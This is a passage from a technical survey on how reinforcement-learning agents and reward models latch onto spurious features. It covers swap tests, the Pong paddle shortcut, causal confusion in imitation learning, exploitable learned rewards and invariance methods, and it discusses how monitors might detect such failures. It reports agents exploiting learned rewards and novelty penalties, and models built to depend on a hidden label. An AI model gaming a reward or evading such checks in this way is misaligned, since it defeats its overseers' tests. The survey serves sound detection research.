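Knowing in advance which features an agent is likely to follow would save work. Brown and Young (2026) studied this with a far larger set of swap tests in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second stage of training with a different goal. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

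The preferences were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in the training required the agents to be consistent about pairs of objects they had never encountered together. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted which object the agent would choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

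Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result in the yellow-line maze. The two studies used different objects and colours, so neither result supports a general rule about what agents follow. The effects of the second training stage are more informative for a list of candidate features:

- Agents still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't have them.
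- If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new feature of the second goal much less than it otherwise would have.

Someone who looked only at the final stage of training would therefore leave relevant features off the list.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It describes an object by a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for each colour or shape that the object has and a 0 for each that it lacks. The agent's values depend on ten latent variables, which are quantities inferred from its behaviour instead of observed directly. Simulated training changes these variables until the value of the training goal $\phi_g$ reaches a fixed level, $1/\tau$. If they start at zero, the value of another object $\phi'$ becomes approximately

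$$v(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi_g}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi_g\rVert^2}$$

The matrix $S$ describes how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses the features with one another. In effect, an object gains value in proportion to its similarity to the goal, and $S$ determines which similarities count.

For example, suppose there is no confusion between features, $S$ has an entry of 1 for each colour and 2 for each shape, and $1/\tau$ is 5. After training on a red cross, the red cross has a value of 5, a blue cross 4 and a red ring 1. If the agent reaches either the blue cross or the red ring, the probability that it chooses the blue cross is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 95%.

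The full data set had 298 agents, including additional agents whose training mazes contained distractor objects. Brown and Young's model predicted the agents' preferences better than the simpler versions they tried. It also worked for agents with two training stages when fitted only to agents with one. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effect of order properly. The study used one algorithm and one type of network, with a single random seed for each training history. Using a single seed is an important limitation given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, although Brown and Young argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for it. For now, such predictions are best used to decide which swap tests to run first.

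### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the conflicting features themselves. The best-known unplanned case comes from Pong, a video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered that agents had learned to position themselves based on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024).

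They confirmed this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. A second test is more convincing, because hiding a paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which could harm an agent for other reasons. In the second test, the opponent stayed visible but stood still after returning the ball, and performance also dropped.

An attribution map would not have revealed the problem. Such a map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, for example by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps for the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly. They showed where the relevant information was but not how the agent used it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that a map of the critic highlighted the end wall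 at least as much as the coin. Comparing images with and without a coin, rather than the map, showed that the coin was irrelevant.

Maps can still suggest candidates for a swap test. If a map highlights an unexpected part of the image, it is worth moving whatever is there.

### Policies that people can read

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut by reading a policy. Their agents convert the image into a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. They then calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about these quantities. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

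This method has a clear advantage over a swap test because nobody had to suspect the opponent's paddle beforehand. It also let the researchers fix the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent.

But a readable policy can contain only the concepts it was given. Delfosse and colleagues specified the types of relation in advance and extracted the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. They acknowledge that their concepts don't cover things like the layout of a maze. An agent that relied on the brightness of the green channel would be hard to describe in terms of objects and distances.

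A second problem is that the tree may not behave like the policy it is meant to explain. Delfosse and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the actions and then fitted a tree to imitate it. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), a network trained to land a simulated spacecraft averaged a score of 241, while a small tree copied from it averaged −197. An accurate reading of that tree would be a poor guide to the network. Delfosse and colleagues also hid the opponent from ordinary deep networks, which failed in the same way, so their evidence does not depend only on the tree.

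*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* offers an alternative, SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly and so avoids copying errors. The paper's example is a grid world with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained only rules for following the wall and not stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. SYMPOL performs less well than a network on harder tasks. In the spacecraft task, its average score was −57, better than the copied tree's but far below the network's.

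### Simplified Atari games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the approach of the Pong tests to other Atari games. They changed values in a game's memory while it ran to recolour objects, stop enemies or remove dangers. Their collection has more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Each agent was a network trained on one game, and they tested it on variations it had not trained on.

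Most of the variations make the game easier, so if an agent does worse in one of these, added difficulty can't be the reason. In Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the simplified version all the cars stand still.

To check that the changes were simplifications, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one game and then play a variation of it. People's scores rose in 13 of 15 games. They fell slightly in one, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. Agents that worked from pixels lost performance in most games. Even IMPALA, their most robust algorithm, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects coped well with new colours but usually not with changes to the game itself.

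Blüml and colleagues interpret these drops in score as evidence of shortcuts. The drops show that the agents depended on something that had changed, but usually don't identify it. They also don't show whether an agent is competently pursuing a proxy goal or is confused by an unfamiliar situation. The motionless opponent in Pong is more informative because it separates two specific features, the paddle and the ball. For a monitor, a simplified game is an easy first test that can show where a more precise swap test is needed.

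### Swap tests for language models

The same procedure works when the agent is a language model and the feature is a piece of text. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the agents could search the web or run Python code. During training, a cue accompanied every factual question, for which a search is useful, and none of the mathematics problems. One of these cues was a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. The test presented the same mathematics problems with and without the cue and compared how often the agent searched:

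$$\Delta = \text{search rate with cue} - \text{search rate without cue}$$

On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the web index tag raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, while accuracy went from 84.4% to 83.0%. A test that checked only the final answers would have shown almost no effect, so a swap test has to record the decision that the feature might affect.

When the mathematics problems came with cues suggesting Python during training, those cues had little effect. The researchers connect this with the agents' lack of progress on those problems. In their experiments, a cue became linked to a tool only if the agent had learned to use that tool well. If this holds more generally, an agent could pass a swap test early in training and fail it later, once it is more capable.

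The reliability of such tests is hard to judge without models already known to depend on a particular feature. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe a way to build such models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They prepared a language model so that reinforcement learning on questions labeled "Distribution: A" raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labeled "Distribution: B" fell from 40% to zero. If a test fails to detect that such a model depends on the label, there is little reason to trust its results on other models.

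### Features that nobody listed

The main limit of swap tests is that they cover only features someone has thought of. The easiest features to overlook are those that never varied in training, and Shah and colleagues give several examples.

In one grid world, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. A designer listing features could easily include the shields and forget episode length.

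Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and its training often included a partner that already knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Nobody had designed the training to produce this failure.

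Longer lists also require many more episodes, because a list of n items contains roughly n²/2 pairs. Brown and Young's 276 pairs required 27,600 episodes for each agent, which was possible because they had built a world in which objects differed only in colour and shape. Testing pairs can also miss an agent that changes its behaviour only when three or more features occur in a particular combination.

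A failed swap test is strong evidence that an agent relies on a feature, if the test includes a baseline and a competence check. Passing every test on a list is much weaker evidence, because the agent may rely on a feature that isn't on the list. In the yellow-line maze, the list contained colour and shape, and the green channel became a candidate only after Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced a red line with a green one.

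## Using interventions to separate causes from correlates

Swap tests cover only features that someone has listed. A more systematic approach is to describe each situation by many variables and use interventions to find which are causes. Researchers developed this approach for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. In the simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw.

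*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on. This is causal confusion, in which a model relies on correlates or effects of what it predicts instead of its causes.

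The light is a good predictor because drivers keep braking for a while, so if it is on, the driver was braking a moment ago and probably still is. In the recordings, the driver's actions control the light, but after deployment the network's actions do. The network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the car never starts to brake for a pedestrian. Replacing the driver with the network causes this distribution shift, even if the road, the weather and the car stay the same.

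### More information and worse driving

A typical sign of causal confusion is that an extra input improves a network's predictions but makes its behaviour worse. De Haan and colleagues point to a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V and gave some of them the car's past positions as an extra input.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
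| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Past positions improved the predictions but nearly halved the distance driven. The number of collisions varied so much that the difference in that row is weak evidence by itself. Past positions are useful to a driver, but they also reveal what the driver was just doing, which the network can copy.

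To test this explanation, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five standard tasks. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Networks with this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, the networks with the input predicted held-out recordings better but still scored lower. The problem doesn't show up in held-out recordings because the same expert made them, so they contain the same correlation.

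### Why the recordings are not enough

One could look for the causes by analysing the recordings with standard causal discovery algorithms, which test whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this in MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The expert's action depends on two variables that describe the car's state, but not on the third variable, the previous action.

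The two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant variable shared 0.654 bits. Once the previous state and action were known, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027. An algorithm using the reduced figures would classify none of the three variables as a cause, and the irrelevant variable had the highest of the three.

The test fails because the car's current state follows from its previous state and action by a fixed rule. Once these are known, the current state adds no information, even though the expert is reacting to it. Causal discovery algorithms usually assume faithfulness, meaning that two variables are statistically independent only if the causal graph implies it. Deterministic rules violate this assumption, and they are common in games and machines.

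### Searching for the right variables

De Haan and colleagues therefore let the agent act. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Describe each observation by $n$ variables. A mask $G$ of ones and zeros determines which of them the network can use.
2. Train one network to predict the expert's actions under every possible mask. For each training example, draw a mask at random, multiply the observation $X$ by it entry by entry, and give the network both the product and the mask: $\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\, G])$. The network needs the mask to distinguish a hidden variable from one that happens to be zero.
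3. Pick a mask, let the network control the agent for an episode, and record the return, which is the episode's total reward.
4. Fit a linear formula to the returns so far, $\text{return} \approx b + \sum_i w_i G_i$. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much the return rises when the network can use variable $i$.
5. Draw the next mask, including each variable with probability $1/(1+e^{-w_i/\tau})$, where the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights affect the choice. Repeat from step 3.
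6. Keep the most probable mask, which contains exactly the variables with positive weights.

Suppose the only variables are whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether the brake light is on. The return is 10 if the network can use only the pedestrian, 1 if only the light, 3 if both and 0 if neither. After one episode with each mask, the weights are 6 for the pedestrian and −3 for the light, so the procedure keeps the pedestrian and hides the light.

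The formula doesn't fit these four returns exactly, because it assumes that a variable is equally useful whichever others are available. But it has only one weight per variable, plus a constant, whereas there are $2^n$ masks, which is more than a billion for Pong's 30 variables.

The procedure worked well in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After tens of episodes, the agents performed nearly as well as those that never received the previous action, and the chosen masks kept the true causes and removed the previous action. GAIL, an adversarial method that trains an agent until its behaviour matches the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. The search needs few episodes because the network has already learned a policy for every mask, and the episodes are used only to choose between them. Training with random masks and then using all the variables,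 a form of the standard technique dropout, helped much less.

If no reward is available, the procedure can query an expert instead. It collects the situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and scores each mask by its agreement with the answers. This method found the right variables with few questions in MountainCar and Hopper, but it was ineffective in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

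Masks work only if causes and correlates are in separate variables. Hiding a variable that mixes them removes part of a cause along with part of the correlate. De Haan and colleagues showed this by rotating the three-dimensional MountainCar observation, so that each new variable mixed the original ones. The rotation lowered the average return from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes, and from −140 to −165 with 20 questions to the expert. For the Atari games, the researchers had to train another network to convert images into suitable variables, a problem called disentanglement, and this conversion itself reduced performance somewhat.

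### Causes of an action and causes of reward

The search finds the variables an agent needs to act like the expert, which may not be the parents of reward. In CoinRun, an obstacle makes a good player jump, but like the wall, it is not a parent of reward. A bonus that the agent receives whatever it does is part of the reward, but the expert has no reason to react to it. If the expert mistakenly headed for the flag, the flag would be a cause of the recorded actions. A monitor that measured only the variables in the final mask could therefore raise alarms about obstacles and miss changes in the bonus.

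The search would also fail in the coin-and-flag game from earlier, in which both objects are in the same place in every training level. A policy that can use only the coin and a policy that can use only the flag would both succeed in every level, with equal returns. They would also never disagree, so there would be nothing useful to ask an expert.

Changing the mask intervenes on the policy, so it can break only correlations that the policy helps create. The driver's behaviour links the brake light to braking, so a new driver can break the link. But the level generator puts the flag next to the coin, so separating them requires intervening on the levels rather than changing how the agent plays.

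### Variants that need less interaction

Trying out masks on a real road would be dangerous, so it helps to know in advance which variable is irrelevant. Often it is the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. For example, a driver might wait at a red light and set off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action would predict every action in this recording correctly except setting off, but on the road it would never set off.

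The problem occurs if consecutive actions are similar and the network can infer the previous action, for example by comparing two frames. Wen and colleagues looked for it in six simulated robot tasks by measuring how well past actions alone predict the next one. In all six, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators whose actions depended more on their own past actions tended to get lower reward, and some imitators of a running robot never started moving.

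Their remedy needs only the recordings. An encoder summarises the observations, and another part of the network chooses the action from the summary. A separate network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the summary and the correct next action, while the encoder learns to make that prediction difficult. The adversary needs the next action because consecutive actions have a lot in common, and the encoder should remove only the information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one. Wen and colleagues report significantly better performance in their robot tasks, but the method removes only a correlate that someone has already identified.

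Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, don't need to know the correlate, the reward or the causal graph, and they don't question the expert. They do need control over how each demonstration starts. They set the system's starting state at random, record the expert from there, and test each variable in the observations as follows:

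1. Look for a part of the starting state that is statistically related to this variable in the first observation.
2. Check whether the same part of the starting state is also related to any of the expert's actions in the first few steps.
3. If no part of the starting state passes both tests, hide the variable.

This works only at the start because earlier events are nearly always common causes of later variables. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on a cart that balances a pole and a robot arm that reaches for a target. They added a coloured mark to each image to reveal the previous action. For the cart, the procedure hid the mark's colour, and the imitator performed almost as well as one trained with the mark covered by hand. For the arm, a gap remained, probably because the image variables still mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

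Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the procedure never hides a variable that affects the expert's actions, although it may keep some that don't. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same policy throughout, reacts within a known number of steps, and attends only to observations that reflect the true state. It also assumes some technical conditions, including that the variables are continuous.

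In a continuous version of the coin-and-flag game, the procedure would place the coin and the flag independently and record an expert's movements. The flag's position would be unrelated to those movements, so the procedure would hide the flag. This intervention succeeds where the search over masks fails, but anyone who can place the two objects independently could also avoid the problem by training a reinforcement learning agent on those levels.

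### Rewards learned from comparisons

If people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it, a network can learn the reward function itself, and any confusion then concerns the causes of reward directly. Usually someone compares two recordings, $A$ and $B$, and says which is better. The network learns a reward $r$ that makes the answers likely under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

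Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the recordings. An agent then trains on the learned reward, as many chatbots do.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested the method in simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. They trained an expert for each task and made it act at random for some fraction of the time, from never to always, which gave 324 recordings of varying quality. They then compared the true rewards of the two recordings in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward network to these comparisons, then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

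| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents trained on the learned reward failed because they found situations, rare or absent in the recordings, where that reward was wrong. Poor training wasn't the cause, since in all three tasks these agents scored higher on the learned reward than the more successful agents trained on the true reward.

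In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed doesn't affect the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the learned reward was high for very fast spinning. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed all the irrelevant inputs from the reward network.

A reward network can depend on the true causes of reward but misrepresent how they affect it. This was the main error in the feeding task, so removing irrelevant inputs didn't help. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth in any direction. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving it further back fitted them well. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

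These two errors would affect a monitor differently. When the spoon is behind the head, a parent of reward has a new value, so a detector that measured only the parents could detect the change. In the reaching task, the parents are the arm's distance from the target and the forces on its joints. A detector that measured only these would not receive joint speed, which the agent was exploiting.

Noise in the comparisons made the learned rewards worse without reducing their accuracy on new comparisons. One reward network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Hidden causes were also a serious problem. In one version of the feeding task, the reward network's inputs left out the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded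 99.0% of the time.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep agents in familiar situations. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original recordings from the agent's behaviour and subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward. This made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well. A novelty score may therefore become less reliable if an agent trains against it. In another attempt, they added comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour in 50 rounds, but the learned reward still led to poor behaviour.

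The experiments used computed preferences, so they don't show how often real people's judgements cause such errors. The method also did better in a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest data set, the learned reward for that task ranked the agents correctly.

Choosing the comparisons more carefully may help. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves, so calm water is a sign that it has reached the goal and stopped. Their algorithm, IMPEC, selects the recordings that should most reduce its uncertainty about the reward and collects enough comparisons to rank them all.

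In a version with lava, agents trained this way had an average return of 17.65, compared with 8.70 for the standard method. The difference came mainly from how many of the five training runs rewarded the spurious goal. With so few runs, the statistical evidence is modest. IMPEC also needs recordings in which one feature appears without the other. If the water were calm only at the goal, no choice of comparisons could show that calm water is worthless.

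### Probing a learned reward function

A learned reward function is easier to test than a policy in one respect, because it accepts any input, including situations that can't occur. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used this to examine reward networks trained by regression on the correct reward for every step of an expert's recordings. Training this way should be easier than learning from comparisons.

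In one grid world, the goal is in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and reaching it brings a reward of 1. The agent covers the goal block when it arrives. An attribution map suggested that the network had learned a different rule: give 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues checked this by editing the images:

- Without any goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
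- With a goal block in each corner and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0.
- With many goal blocks, the output was strongly negative.

These edits show that the network had learned the wrong rule, but the rule did little harm. In a world with two goals, agents trained on the network's output did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The output was near 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The rule would fail if the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, because an agent would then earn reward by touching that object.

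The researchers found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The reward network relied mainly on the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead. After the researchers removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier, but agents trained on it still scored 540, compared with 934 for agents trained on the true reward.

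A large change in a reward network's output is therefore weak evidence of harm. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same, while swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes could change the agent's behaviour completely. So a monitor that raised an alarm whenever a change in the surroundings altered the predicted reward would produce false alarms.

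### Asking people for the cause

People who teach an agent usually know why they prefer one action to another, and recent methods collect these reasons during training. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) pairs each comparison with a reason in ordinary language. In the main experiment, a simulated robot must handle the larger of two cubes. When it learns to pick up a cube, the larger one is always red, so a reward network can use colour instead of size. The reason given for the preference is that the cube is larger.

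The method, ReCouPLe, represents a recording by a list of numbers $\phi$ and the reason by another list $u$, which comes from a language model. It splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes to the reward. Training requires the first part to explain the preference. In the version that did best on the cubes, training also penalises any difference between the two recordings in how much reward the remainder contributes. A feature unrelated to the reason should then have no effect on the comparison.

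Hwang and colleagues tested the reward networks with the colours swapped. On the task of picking up a cube, a standard network identified the better recording 54% of the time, compared with 82% for ReCouPLe. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. In a harder version, where the network received images, ReCouPLe raised accuracy from 17% to 71%.

The formula alone doesn't stop a network from representing colour, rather than size, in the direction $u$, but the training data make this difficult. ReCouPLe also learned a second task, placing a cube, in which the larger cube was always blue, so colour didn't reliably indicate the stated reason. Such invariance across environments can be useful even without reasons, but a network that learned both tasks without them reached only 60%, so the reasons did contribute. However, the experiments used only simulations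 and automatically generated reasons. Real explanations may be vague or wrong, and collecting them takes time.

Recording where an expert looks takes less effort from the expert. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games and driving in a simulator. Training penalizes the imitating network if the most active regions of its internal map of the image differ from the regions where the person looked. After training, the network works without the eye tracker.

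GABRIL improved Atari scores by an average of 13.0% over behavioural cloning, and by 27.1% in versions with the previous action printed on the screen. In the driving simulator, the improvement was about 8%. In two games examined more closely, the method still worked reasonably well when only a fifth of the recordings had gaze data. In DemonAttack, the printed action reduced the average score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL recovered only part of that loss, raising the score to 437.

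Gaze shows where the relevant information is but not which property matters. Someone who looks at a large red cube could be interested in its size or its colour. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is right next to the wall, so a blurred record of the player's gaze would probably include both. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method doesn't address the copycat problem. Even when a person ignores a printed number, a network can still infer the previous action from the movement of objects the person looks at.

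A teacher can also mark the relevant objects. In the example of Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. Suppose that it measures how far each object is from its usual place and moves its hand by

$$\text{hand} = w_1 \times \text{cup} + w_2 \times \text{bowl}$$

The two objects always move together in the demonstrations, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't show which weights are right. If the cup later moves 10 cm to the right and the bowl 10 cm to the left, the weights (1, 0) take the hand to the cup, (0, 1) take it to the bowl's side, and (0.5, 0.5) leave it where it was.

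To determine the weights, the teacher attaches small printed markers to the relevant objects and can also name objects aloud. The robot detects the markers' positions with its camera, and part of the network learns to predict these positions from the image. The rest of the network first learns from images that show only the marked or named objects. The robot then learns to extract the same information from complete images with the markers digitally removed, so it needs no markers or instructions when it works alone.

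In the coffee-making task, people took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers. Dai and colleagues report that teachers needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall, and that the robots did better in unfamiliar scenes than robots trained with existing methods.

Markers could be especially useful for a monitor, because they produce a network that estimates the positions of the objects that matter to the task. But to detect a decoupling, a monitor also needs the positions of the correlates, such as the bowl, and a teacher has no reason to mark those. Naming the cause also doesn't ensure that a network relies on it. ReCouPLe ranked the wrong recording higher in 18% of the colour-swapped tests for picking up a cube, even though every comparison in the cube experiment came with the reason that the cube was larger.

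## Comparing training environments to find stable predictors of reward

Changing masks, levels or starting states requires control over the agent or its surroundings. Without that control, researchers can look for differences that already exist in the training data. Recordings from two versions of a game, or from two factories, usually differ in how some of the variables arise, much as if someone had intervened on them. The mechanism that determines reward from its causal parents should be the same in all of these environments, because changing another variable's mechanism does not alter it. But the relation between reward and a spurious correlate depends on other mechanisms, such as the rule that places a flag, and these may differ between environments. A predictive relation that stays the same across environments is called an invariance, and it may indicate a cause of reward.

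### A regression in two environments

Suppose that a game's reward $Y$ depends on one cause, $X_1$, and that the screen has a slightly unreliable score display, $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{display noise}$$

All of these quantities average zero. In environment A, $X_1$ and the noise in the reward each have a variance of 1. In environment B, each has a variance of 4. The display noise has a variance of 1 in both. The display is an effect of the reward, so altering it by hand wouldn't change the reward. Fitting a linear regression in each environment gives these coefficients:

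| Variables in the regression | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Only the regression on the cause is the same in both. To see why the last row changes, consider what a gap between $X_2$ and $X_1$ means. It can come from noise in the reward or from noise in the display. In A these are equally large, so the best guess attributes half of the gap to the reward. In B the reward noise makes up four fifths of the variance, so the best guess is

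$$X_1 + 0.8\,(X_2 - X_1) = 0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2$$

Ordinary training would use the display, because adding it to $X_1$ lowers the average squared error from 1 to 0.5 in A and from 4 to 0.8 in B. But if a fault in B raised the variance of the display noise to 100, the error of the regression on both variables would rise to about 64, while the error with $X_1$ alone would stay at 4.

The example is adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which uses different variances. *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a recent defence of invariance, returns to this example and argues that the search for invariance recovers the process that generated the outcome. But whether it does depends on what differs between the environments. If only the variance of $X_1$ changed, the regression on both variables would have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 in every environment, so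 it would look as stable as the regression on $X_1$ alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. In its linear form, it has four steps:

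1. Choose a subset of the observed variables. The empty subset counts too.
2. Test whether a single set of coefficients could predict the target from this subset in every environment, with errors that have the same distribution everywhere and don't depend on the variables in the subset.
3. Reject the subset if the data contradict this.
4. Repeat for all subsets, and report only the variables that belong to every subset that survived.

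The last step makes the procedure safe. With high probability, the true set of parents passes the test in every environment. If it does, any variable in all the subsets that pass must be a parent.

In one version of the score example, the variance of $X_1$ is 1 in A and 4 in B, while both kinds of noise have a variance of 1 in both environments. The empty subset fails because the variance of the reward rises from 2 to 5. The display alone fails because its coefficient changes from 0.67 to 0.83. The subset with only $X_1$ passes, and so does the subset with both variables. Only $X_1$ is in both passing subsets, so the procedure correctly reports it.

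If the environments differed only in the display noise, the reward would have the same distribution in both, and the empty subset would pass the invariance test. The procedure would then report no causes, which is uninformative but not wrong.

Peters and colleagues don't require knowing which variables changed between environments. They assume that nothing intervened on the target, and their main results also assume that no hidden variable affects both the target and its predictors. The original two-environment example breaks the first assumption because the reward is noisier in B. Even the regression on $X_1$ then has a different error variance in each environment, so the procedure rejects every subset. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason for a method that compares only the best predictions and lets the size of the errors vary.

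Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with measurements of gene activity, some from experiments that disabled a gene. The activity of one gene varied more in those experiments than in the ordinary data, so the test rejected the empty subset of predictors. The relation between that gene's activity and a second gene's showed no significant change, so the second gene passed as a plausible cause. The test relied on experiments that disabled genes other than these two.

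The procedure has two practical drawbacks for games. The number of subsets doubles with each additional variable, as does the number of masks in de Haan and colleagues' search. The procedure also needs meaningful variables, but a game image consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes reward.

### Causes of later reward

The parents of reward are enough to predict the reward at the current step, but an agent that plans ahead needs to predict its return, the total reward still to come. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Two states can have the same position and angle but very different returns, because the pole is at rest in one and falling in the other. To predict the return, the agent also needs the velocities of the cart and the pole. These velocities affect later positions and angles,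 so they are ancestors of later rewards but not parents of the current one.

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, therefore search for all the ancestors of reward. A block MDP is a family of environments with the same hidden states, dynamics and reward function, but different observations. Each observation can come from only one hidden state, so it is enough to identify that state. The researchers first use invariant causal prediction to find the variables that predict reward. They then treat each of these as a new target, look for the current variables that predict its value at the next time step, and repeat until they find no new variables. In CartPole, the first round should find the position and the angle, and the second the velocities.

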